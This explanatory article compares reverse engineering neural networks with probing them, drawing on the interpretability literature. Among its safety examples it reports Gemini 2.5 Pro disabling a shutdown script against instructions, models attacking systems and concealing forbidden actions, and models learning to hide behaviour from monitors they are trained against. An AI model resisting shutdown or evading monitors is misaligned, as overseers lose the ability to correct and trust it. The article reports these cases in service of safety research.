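# Reverse Engineering Neural Networks as Programs versus Probing Them Statistically

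## What a trained network contains and two ways to study it

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network does well on example data, for instance at predicting the next word of a text. Engineers write the training procedure and the arithmetic that combines the weights with an input, but they do not write the method the finished network uses to solve its task, and they almost never know what that method is.

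Researchers study what a trained network contains in two ways. In reverse engineering, also called "decompiling", they treat the network as a stored algorithm and try to recover its steps in a form a person can read. In statistical probing, they measure how well they can predict some property of the input, or of the network's behaviour, from the numbers the network produces while it runs. They do this without recovering the algorithm.

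### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model is a network that predicts the next word. After "The dogs by the gate", "bark" would be a good continuation and "barks" would be a grammatical mistake. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Tokens can be whole words or fragments of words, but this example treats each word as one token. The table of vectors is part of the weights and is the same for every sentence. Everything the model then computes from this sentence is an activation, and the activations change if "dogs" becomes "dog".

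Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each position in the sentence has a vector, called the residual stream, that begins as the vector looked up for the word there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with one set of weights and "writes" to it by adding its result. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

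A standard layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. The example needs them: the verb comes right after "gate", which is singular, so something about "dogs" has to reach the vector at "gate" before the model can favour "bark". The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and is made of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, in the original transformer one that turns negative sums into zero. A further set of weights then determines what the neuron adds back to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out in equations. For the first layer, with h₀ for the looked-up vectors and a rescaling step left out, they come to:

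h′₁ = h₀ + Attention₁(h₀)

h₁ = h′₁ + MLP₁(h′₁)

The next layer does the same with h₁, and so on through the last layer. A final set of weights then turns the vector at "gate" into a score for every possible next word.

Since layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector is the looked-up vector plus a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask which contribution raised "bark" above "barks". The individual entries of the stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that read from it or write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect one entry to stand for "plural", and researchers look instead for a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of entries. A single neuron inside an MLP, however, can be meaningful to study, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

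### One question asked of the same network

Suppose two researchers both want to know how this model handles the fact that "dogs" is plural. (The example is invented; the procedures are standard.)

A researcher using probes collects a few thousand sentences, labels a noun in each as singular or plural, and records the activations at that noun after one layer. She then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If it does well on new sentences, she has learned that the noun's number can be predicted from the activations at that layer, and she can repeat the measurement at all the other layers and at the word "gate". Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without disturbing the system.

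Reverse engineers begin with the weights. They look for the parts of the model that write the difference between "dog" and "dogs" into the stream, the attention head that carries it to "gate", and the features of that head's weights that make it select "dogs" rather than the other words. Then they look for the later neurons that read the result and make "bark" more likely. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, they can multiply the weights an early layer writes with by the weights a much later layer reads with, and the product measures how strongly the two are connected through the stream. If they succeed, they can describe the model's computation as a step-by-step procedure.

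According to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse engineering starts from the network's components and looks for their roles, while concept-based work, in which they include probing, starts from a role and looks for components that fill it. A researcher probing for plurality has to decide beforehand that it is worth looking for. A reverse engineer may find something nobody had thought to label, but may also spend months without finding anything he can interpret. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) makes a related distinction between what a network represents and what operations it performs on those representations.

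The findings that come out of such work differ in strength, and it helps to arrange them as a ladder:

1. A classifier can predict the property from the activations.
2. The network uses the property to produce its output.
3. This is the algorithm that computes the property and acts on it.

A successful probe supports only the claim that a property can be predicted from the network's activations. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately, after the network is finished, and without reference to the network's own task. The network might encode the grammatical number of "dogs" in its activations but choose the verb on some other basis.

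To show that the network uses the plural direction, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the direction from the vector at "gate" and checking whether "barks" becomes more likely than "bark". That result would be evidence of use, but it wouldn't identify the algorithm. Barez and colleagues call it a much weaker claim than having precisely identified the mechanism. For example, two models might both start making agreement mistakes when the direction is removed, even though one works out a noun's number from its ending and the other has memorised the number of every common noun. The intervention cannot distinguish the two models, but they would probably behave differently on "The blickets by the gate".

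### Where probing came from

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the internal states of a translation network. Unlike older translation systems, the network had no syntax built in, and they wanted to know how much it had learned on its own.

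The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who worked on image classifiers. They attached linear classifiers to successive layers of ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and had each one predict the object. The probe on the first block of layers got 94% of the validation images wrong and the probe on the last block got 31% wrong, with error falling at almost every step between them. A layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so they explain the improvement as the result of layers rearranging information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A linear probe thus measures how accessible a property is rather than whether the information exists at all.

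Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, mostly among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who found that many properties can be read out of language networks, including parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length. They agreed less on what a good score meant. Belinkov found that some took it as a sign of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these words, and others as evidence of how the network did its job. This last interpretation goes well beyond showing that a probe can recover the information, and early work largely assumed that the network used what the probe had found.

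### Where reverse engineering came from

Researchers were already trying to read algorithms out of trained networks in the early 1990s. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues worked with networks that read a string of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and decide at the end whether the string obeys some rule. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table giving the next state for each state and symbol, can do the same job. For example, an automaton that rejects every string with three 0s in a row needs four states: no 0 just read, one 0 just read, two 0s just read, and already rejected.

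Their method divided each neuron's range into a few equal intervals, which split the space of possible activations into boxes. Each box the network visited became a state. They recorded which box each symbol led to, and a standard algorithm merged the redundant states. In one test, a program generated a random ten-state rule, which the researchers did not look at until they had trained the networks and extracted an automaton. They guessed the rule correctly. The networks misclassified some of the 65,535 test strings, usually under 1%, and the automaton made no mistakes.

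This was a complete success as a way to discover the rule, but it is a slightly inaccurate account of the network. It leaves out the network's errors, so it describes what the network approximates and not quite what it does. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported a second difficulty. Different interval sizes gave different automata from the same network, and several of these could fit all the training strings, so a rule of thumb was needed to pick one. Kolen had objected in 1994 that tiny differences in a network's starting state might grow until the extracted states no longer had a fixed meaning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on seven standard grammars and found that the starting state made very little difference. Those grammars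 need only three to six states, so the result answers Kolen's objection only for small problems whose solution is known.

The modern work began with vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. Their best example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Each neuron receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights are positive along the shape of the curve and negative where the earlier detector responds most to the opposite orientation, so one can more or less see from them how the neuron detects a curve. The researchers also found that later circle and spiral detectors rely on the curve detectors, and they set weights by hand to build a curve detector that behaved much like the original. They did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

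Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the programme to language models and compared it to recovering source code from a compiled program. They started with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They had made much less progress with MLPs and called this a major weakness of their work.

### Features, superposition and circuits

*Zoom In* also supplied much of the vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, often to single neurons. Barez and colleagues, however, count something as a feature only if it both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with that concept. "The model has a plural feature" can therefore express either of the two lower claims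 on the ladder, depending on who is speaking.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights much harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues suspected that such neurons come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. They had found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 whose signal was spread in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition is geometrically possible because an n-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles, though only n at exact right angles. As long as cars and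 dogs seldom appear together, a later layer can still separate the two signals. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. If it is right, it is a bigger problem for studying a network neuron by neuron than for probing, because a probing classifier weighs all the neurons of a layer together.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular task. In Olah's circuits, the components were features and the connections were weights. In later work on transformers, the components may also be whole attention heads or MLPs.

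### The word "mechanistic"

Much of this research, from both traditions, is now called mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings of the term. The narrow technical sense covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, while the broad technical sense covers any work that describes a network's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers all work by one particular research community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research.

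Olah coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. The distinction was real in computer vision, but when the same people turned to language models, others had already been studying those models' internals for years with probes and other tools. The newcomers often came from outside academic machine learning, many of them worried about the dangers of AI, and until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and forums. NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing existing methods. By then, whether work was called mechanistic depended more on who did it than on the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community. The guide classed activation patching (copying an activation from one run of a network into another) as mechanistic,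 but classed the paper it credited for the technique as non-mechanistic.

Researchers have tried to tighten the definition but have not agreed on one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and it excludes concept-based work. Sharkey and colleagues define the field by its focus on how networks generalise, and they include probes. Barez and colleagues do not count an ordinary probe as mechanistic, but they say it can become so once someone uses the direction it found to intervene on the network. A paper presented as mechanistic may therefore support any of the three claims on the ladder, and readers can tell which only from its experiments.

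## The arguments of principle on each side

Researchers disagree about how far reverse engineering is worth pursuing. Some think finding a readable algorithm would justify years of work, and some doubt that a large network contains one. Others don't much mind whether it does, as long as they can solve practical problems without finding it.

### Marr's levels of analysis

Part of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions about the same network. Davies and Khakzar sort these questions with a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information, brains included. It has three levels, which "The dogs by the gate" can illustrate:

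- **Computational theory** describes the system's goal, meaning which outputs it should produce for which inputs. Here, the verb should agree in number with its subject.
- **Representations and algorithms** covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure takes it from one to the other. A direction for "plural" would be a representation, and moving it from "dogs" to "gate" would be a step in the algorithm.
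- **Implementation** covers how a physical or software medium carries this out. Here that means particular attention heads, neurons and weights.

To explain a network at the middle level, a researcher must work out what the activations stand for and what procedure the arithmetic carries out. Merely calling the activations the representations and the arithmetic from first layer to last the algorithm explains neither. Davies and Khakzar therefore divide this work into semantic interpretation, which studies the representations, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations on them. Probing is semantic and decompiling is algorithmic, so a good probe for plurality does not compete with a recovered procedure for agreement. A reverse engineer would need to know what the vectors represent before describing what the model does with them.

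Evidence about what a network represents can be mistaken for evidence about the algorithm it runs. Davies and Khakzar describe an influential early example, the "pipeline hypothesis" about Google's language model BERT. Researchers compared how well probes did at different linguistic tasks across BERT's layers, and concluded that BERT recognises surface features first, then syntax, then meaning, in the same order as older language-processing software. But the probes only measured representations, and a probe might read syntax most easily from a middle layer even if no later layer uses it.

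Even after separating the questions, people disagree about whether the middle level of a large network has an algorithm that a person could read. Those who think it does may still disagree about whether finding it is worth their time.

### The compiled-program analogy

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) extended Elhage and colleagues' comparison of a neural network to a compiled program. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions. In Olah's analogy, the network's weights correspond to the binary, and its architecture to the processor that runs it. The activations correspond to the contents of the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable in the program.

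One argument for reverse engineering compares a neural network to a compiled program. A network's weights and architecture determine what it computes, just as a binary and the processor's rules determine what a program does. People can recover readable code from binaries whose source they have never seen, so it should be possible to recover readable code from a network too.

The analogy with ordinary programs also helps with questions about networks that seem hopeless, because the same question about a program often has a clearer answer. For example, a network accepts far more inputs than anyone could test. The same is true of a word processor, and engineers get round this by reading its code, which is finite.

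But the analogy breaks down because nobody wrote source code for a trained network. A compiled program began as source code that somebody had to be able to read, and compilation usually preserves some of its structure, such as the division into functions. Training rewards a low error rate, and ordinary training does not reward readability, so a network may have no readable original to recover.

Variables are also harder to find in a neural network. A processor's instructions refer to definite places in memory, whereas no single entry of the residual stream is special, and if superposition is real, the directions that matter overlap. So researchers must work out how to divide up the activations before they can read any instructions. (This is the problem of "interpretable bases" in Olah's title; a basis is a set of directions along which one measures a vector.) Researchers disagree about how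 hard this is. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that a network's own neurons are already legible units.

It can even be unclear where the program ends. A current model may write thousands of words of reasoning, choosing each word partly at random, and call other software along the way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists this among the reasons nearly complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach. Decompiling the network would produce the code for only one step of this long process.

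The analogy with decompiling a program shows that a network's weights and architecture hold all the information about how it turns an input into an output. But the analogy gives no reason to expect the decompiled version to be short, or to consist of ideas that people would recognise.

### Behaviour on inputs nobody has tested

A more practical argument for recovering the algorithm concerns prediction:

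1. The weights are the same for every input, so a correct and complete account of the algorithm holds for every input.
2. A correlation that someone has measured on one set of inputs may fail on another.
3. The behaviour that people most need to predict may appear only on inputs that nobody has tried.
4. So they need the algorithm.

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, gives prediction in novel situations as a main reason for pursuing the approach. For example, a probe might do equally well on the two models that handle "dogs" differently, one by the noun's ending and the other from memory. Someone who knew their algorithms could say in advance which model was likely to fail on "blickets". Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering could perhaps even help anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built. *Datasets Determine the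 Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) returns to that passage as a statement of why the field exists.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives the fullest recent defence of reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program with print statements, which display individual values as the program runs. Each attempt yields a few bits of information, and together they can give a misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's whole state as it runs, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming against its developers. He also expects future systems to look very different from current ones. He argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons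 may stop working at any time, but that people who understand why it works have some chance of seeing the failure coming.

The weak point is the word "complete" in the first premise. Researchers have explained only parts of large models, and they check those explanations on data, much as they check a probe. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to handle a particular task. Those components did less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other parts of the model were probably involved. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay raised the more general possibility that each small region of the possible inputs has a good mechanistic explanation but no single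 explanation covers them all.

People can also predict some new behaviour without knowing the model's algorithm. Nanda and colleagues cite the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If that is right, removing the direction should make the model comply, and researchers can test this. The finding is a claim about use, on the middle rung of the ladder, but it still has implications for situations that the model's developers never intended. A partial account of a mechanism may well generalise better than a correlation, but the argument guarantees this only for a complete account.

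### Concepts nobody has labelled

A researcher has to choose a concept before she can probe for it, but a network may rely on properties that people have no word for. She may therefore miss something the network depends on, no matter how many probes she trains. Sharkey and colleagues say reverse engineering is necessary because AI differs from humans.

This is a good argument against relying on labelled probes alone, but a weaker one for recovering algorithms, because some methods can search for unlabelled features without recovering an algorithm. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, without being given meanings for those entries. Nanda and colleagues describe a project that used SAEs to study why language models make things up. Its members found dictionary entries that seemed to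 respond to people or things depending on whether the model could recall facts about them. Artificially increasing the entries' activity could make the model give an invented answer instead of "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers had found a feature they weren't looking for and shown that it affected behaviour, without knowing the algorithm behind it.

Reverse engineers start from a network's components, which makes it difficult to decide which ones to study. Davies and Khakzar point out that models with billions of weights have millions of neurons, far too many to study each in detail, and that researchers have no generally accepted way to pick out the important ones. A reverse engineer who finds a component with an unfamiliar role must also explain it to other people. She can describe what the component responds to and what the network does with the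 result, which tells them more than a label would.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott argue that researchers should study large neural networks from the top down, beginning with patterns across many neurons, rather than starting with the individual parts. They regard these networks as complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts with countless weak, nonlinear connections and show properties that the parts lack. Scientists, they argue, do not understand such systems by tracing the parts. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain what a person does by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

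Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. The weights of such a model take up terabytes. People want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte, which would mean compressing the model by a factor of about a billion. If that were possible, they say, one could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, it "would have been a solved problem ages ago". A summary that captured only the main patterns would omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

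The argument about length is right that nobody will get a frontier model into a paragraph. But programmers understand large programs without such a summary, by looking up the part that matters for their question. An explanation can also be much simpler than the network it explains, as were the automata that Giles and colleagues extracted, which classified strings more accurately than the original networks. However, those networks had learned a short rule, and there is no reason to think that the rule for English is short.

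Gao answers that circuits are already getting simpler. A well-known circuit published in 2022 for a simple language-model behaviour contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in all. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. However, the team trained new models specially to have few connections, and he acknowledges that this makes the comparison difficult. He guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models.

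A commenter on Gao's essay argued that complexity remains a problem even if a person only has to answer one question at a time and can look up the relevant details. To be certain of the answer, they would still have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong, which requires all of the detail. Programmers can often rely on the boundaries between modules to keep the rest of the code from interfering, but a transformer has few such boundaries because every layer adds to the same residual stream. The commenter concluded that full understanding is unattainable, and that anyone who settles for good but uncertain answers is doing much the same thing as the pragmatists.

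Philosophers of science have used the comparison with biology to reach the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and Hiscott. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), complain that explainable-AI research divides a system into small problems and never shows how it works as a whole. They recommend the strategies life scientists use to discover mechanisms, combining several kinds of evidence to work out how a system's parts are organised and what each contributes. Biologists explain a heartbeat with valves, muscle cells and electrical signals, which lie between subatomic particles and the whole animal in scale, and they picked those parts because they were useful for explaining it. On this view, the complexity of a network is a reason to look for the right parts, which may be much larger than neurons. Williams and colleagues, in *Mechanistic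 Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), also think the field aims to uncover causal mechanisms, but they think it needs continuing help from philosophers to clarify its concepts and examine its assumptions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's track record. They list five lines of research that raised high hopes and then disappointed, and call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". But one of the five is saliency maps, which Olah coined the word "mechanistic" to exclude, so the list is weaker evidence against reverse engineering than it looks. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists successes instead. In one, researchers designed better alternatives to the transformer after others had discovered induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern the model has seen earlier in the text. But his list has the same flaw,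 because it also mixes several kinds of interpretability, including a 2013 image-classification method that highlights parts of the input.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down alternative called representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern across many neurons that goes with some trait, such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress it. Researchers using this method still look inside the network and work at Marr's middle level, but they give up on recovering the algorithm.

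### Many heuristics and no single program

Someone who rejects the analogy with the weather might still doubt that there is one algorithm to find. Training keeps any change to the weights that lowers the error, and many rough rules together can lower it as much as one exact rule. If a network learns this way, a reverse engineer who expects a clean program will instead find a collection of partial rules.

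Suppose our model has learned three rules. One favours a verb that matches the nearest noun, another favours a verb that matches the first noun, and a third discounts any noun after "by" or "near". Each rule adds to the score of "bark" or "barks". After "The dogs by the gate", the nearest-noun rule favours "barks", but the other two outweigh it. The model gets the answer right, although no part of it identifies the subject. Its goal, at Marr's computational level, is as simple as before, but its algorithm adds up the scores from rules that can disagree.

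Hendrycks and Hiscott compare a network's decisions to a driver's choice between two nearly identical parking spaces. Sometimes there is a clear reason, such as a tree that gives shade. More often, the choice depends on countless small factors that the driver could not list. They conclude that we are only assuming that an AI system reasons by specific processes people could understand.

A vote is still an algorithm, however, and listing its rules and their strengths would be a successful decompilation. The difficulty lies in how long the list is and whether its items make sense. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer some encouragement on the second point. They usually had to switch off many neurons in a language model before it got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still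 make sense of them.

Overlapping rules also complicate experiments. When researchers remove one component, others may compensate, so the output may hardly change even though the component normally matters. Nanda and colleagues cite this effect, known as self-repair, as one reason they cannot get clean information from interventions. Researchers also lack an obvious definition of a single rule. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, set out to explain how circuits compete during training and ended up arguing that researchers first need a much clearer idea of what a circuit is. If nobody can say how to separate one rule from another, "many heuristics" and "one complicated algorithm" may be two descriptions of the same network.

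### The argument from payoff

Nanda and colleagues' case for simpler methods depends less on what networks are like. They want advanced AI to turn out well and their research to help within about ten years. They have found it easy to fool themselves about whether they are making progress, and think the best protection is an objective task with a clear result. Simple methods often do well on such tasks. They conclude that researchers should judge a method by its results on tasks, try the simplest methods first, and treat full reverse engineering as "one bet among several".

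Much of this comes from their experience with SAEs, which they spent a large part of 2024 working on. They had hoped SAEs would give an interpretable version of any activation, and they measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from only a few dictionary entries. The accuracy improved, but they could not say what a smaller error meant while some error remained. They learned more by testing SAEs on tasks, where the SAEs often did no better than simpler methods.

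The recommended procedure is to start with a distant goal and then find a task that researchers can attempt now and whose solution would be evidence of progress towards it. In one case, the team wanted to know whether apparently bad behaviour by Gemini 2.5 Pro really was bad. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems and learned that it would shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and hypothesised that it was confused, since it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without training a probe or looking for a circuit, so if the case counts against reverse engineering, it also counts against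 probing.

Partial knowledge can also be enough when researchers do look inside a model. Anthropic's team used a single pair of prompts to derive a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations. Subtracting it from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations reduced the model's awareness of being tested.

Nanda and colleagues recognise that a task can give misleading results. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score very well on a badly designed test and miss real deception. They also say that tasks don't have to be narrow. In one of their examples, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. This tests understanding, and reverse engineers could take the test under the same conditions as anyone else. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably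 worked.

Yogesh, a blogger, thinks this arrangement will still push researchers away from understanding models. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), he imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for whether a chosen number has improved. He argues that work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, and now has to beat methods that are neither. As a result, he expects the surviving projects to be those that improved the number, whether or not anyone learned anything. His example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use a language model to translate activations into English. Anthropic acknowledges that the translator might describe things the activations do not contain, and that one cannot trace which part of an activation led to which words.

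Gao disputes the premise that only practical tasks give clear feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from a written explanation of its features and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also replace everything outside a proposed circuit with its average value and check whether the behaviour persists. They are still far from perfect scores on these tests, and he says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of. He takes this as evidence that there is plenty of room for measurable progress, although a pragmatist could fairly take it as a sign of how far away the goal is.

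Another commenter on his essay thought there was a limit to what simple monitoring methods could achieve. If developers find a signal of bad behaviour inside a model and then train the model not to produce that signal, they may teach it to hide the behaviour. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead. This is a serious worry about how people would use probes, but it also applies to any partial account of a circuit that developers train against.

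These arguments rest on a disagreement about the future that neither side has the evidence to settle. Nanda and colleagues expect long-term progress to come from shorter steps with feedback at each one, while Gao expects future systems to be so different that only deep understanding will carry over. The two sides may differ less in practice than these arguments suggest. The commenter who called full understanding unattainable also wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they seemed more likely to remain useful for very different systems.

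### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's team was the first to change course, reducing its work on SAEs in March 2025 and announcing a wider change of direction on 1 December. It said that an additional researcher would probably do more good working on safety-related tasks with modern models than on ambitious reverse engineering, though it did not call such reverse engineering useless or say it should stop.

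Anthropic looked like the main holdout at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more work on mechanistic interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that the comparison favoured their own approach, because an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's priorities had shifted too. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

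The two laboratories have reached similar positions, but Lindsey's reasons put more weight on looking inside the model. DeepMind's researchers could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what it had written. Lindsey worries that this will become less effective, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without any written reasoning. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It also wants to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions, which often means working out what the model was "thinking" at the time. A probe might be enough for monitoring, but investigating an incident requires finding its causes, and therefore evidence from at least the second rung of the ladder.

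Lindsey's team has never worked quite as DeepMind recommends. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to start with an interesting question and explore it freely, and he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

Gao, who works at OpenAI, still defends the original goal, though he stresses that he speaks for himself and not for the company's interpretability team. OpenAI's leadership has also shown some interest in that direction. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in late 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

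## Correlational evidence: what a probe measures

Researchers can learn a good deal about a large model by training probes on it, even if they doubt that anyone will soon decompile it. Results are easy to get but need careful interpretation, because a probe is itself a trained model. When it predicts a property well, some of its accuracy may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from the network.

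### Training a linear probe

Take again the researcher who labelled nouns like "dogs" as plural or singular. For each noun she has a label y, which is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and a vector h, the residual stream at that noun after one chosen layer. She uses most of her sentences to fit a vector w and a number b in the formula

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

and keeps the rest to measure the probe's accuracy. The model's own weights stay fixed.

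The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation extends along the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns z = w·h + b into a probability. For example, z = 0 gives 50% and z = 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe can succeed only if a flat boundary separates most of the plural activations from most of the singular ones.

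She needs the held-out sentences because h has so many entries. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 4,097 points in any way, unless the points happen to fall in a special arrangement. A perfect score on a few thousand training sentences may therefore be meaningless. Testing on new sentences exposes this kind of overfitting, but not a probe that has memorised that "dogs" is plural and simply recognises the word. A careful researcher therefore also keeps some nouns out of the training set. She also compares the score with that of a trivial guess, since a probe that always answers "singular" will score 70% if 70% of the nouns are singular.

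The difference-of-means probe is even simpler. The researcher averages the plural activations to get μ₁ and the singular ones to get μ₀, and sets w = μ₁ − μ₀. To classify a new noun, she projects its activation onto w and checks which side of the midpoint between the two means it falls on. Unlike a fitted probe, this one can't put weight on an entry unrelated to grammatical number just because that entry helps cancel noise in another. As a result, it is often somewhat less accurate, but it is also less prone to overfitting the training set.

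Other researchers replace the linear formula with a small MLP, since a network might store a property in a form that no linear boundary can separate. An MLP probe can detect properties that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute more of the property itself instead of reading it from the network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score highly by memorising each word's label. If it learns to label the vector for "walk" as a verb, to take an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), it will often be right, but only because the vector identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this memorisation with a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "walk" might be tagged as an adjective wherever it appeared.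 The network's training gave it no information about these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose one probe for plurality scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on arbitrary ones, so its selectivity is 5. Another scores 92% and 60%, so its selectivity is 32. The first probe is slightly more accurate, but its 90% shows that it can memorise arbitrary labels, so it may have memorised the real ones too. The second probe is bad at memorising, so its 92% is better evidence that the network itself separates plural nouns from singular ones.

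Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern in ELMo, a language network from 2018 that builds its vectors with recurrent layers. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
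| MLP, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

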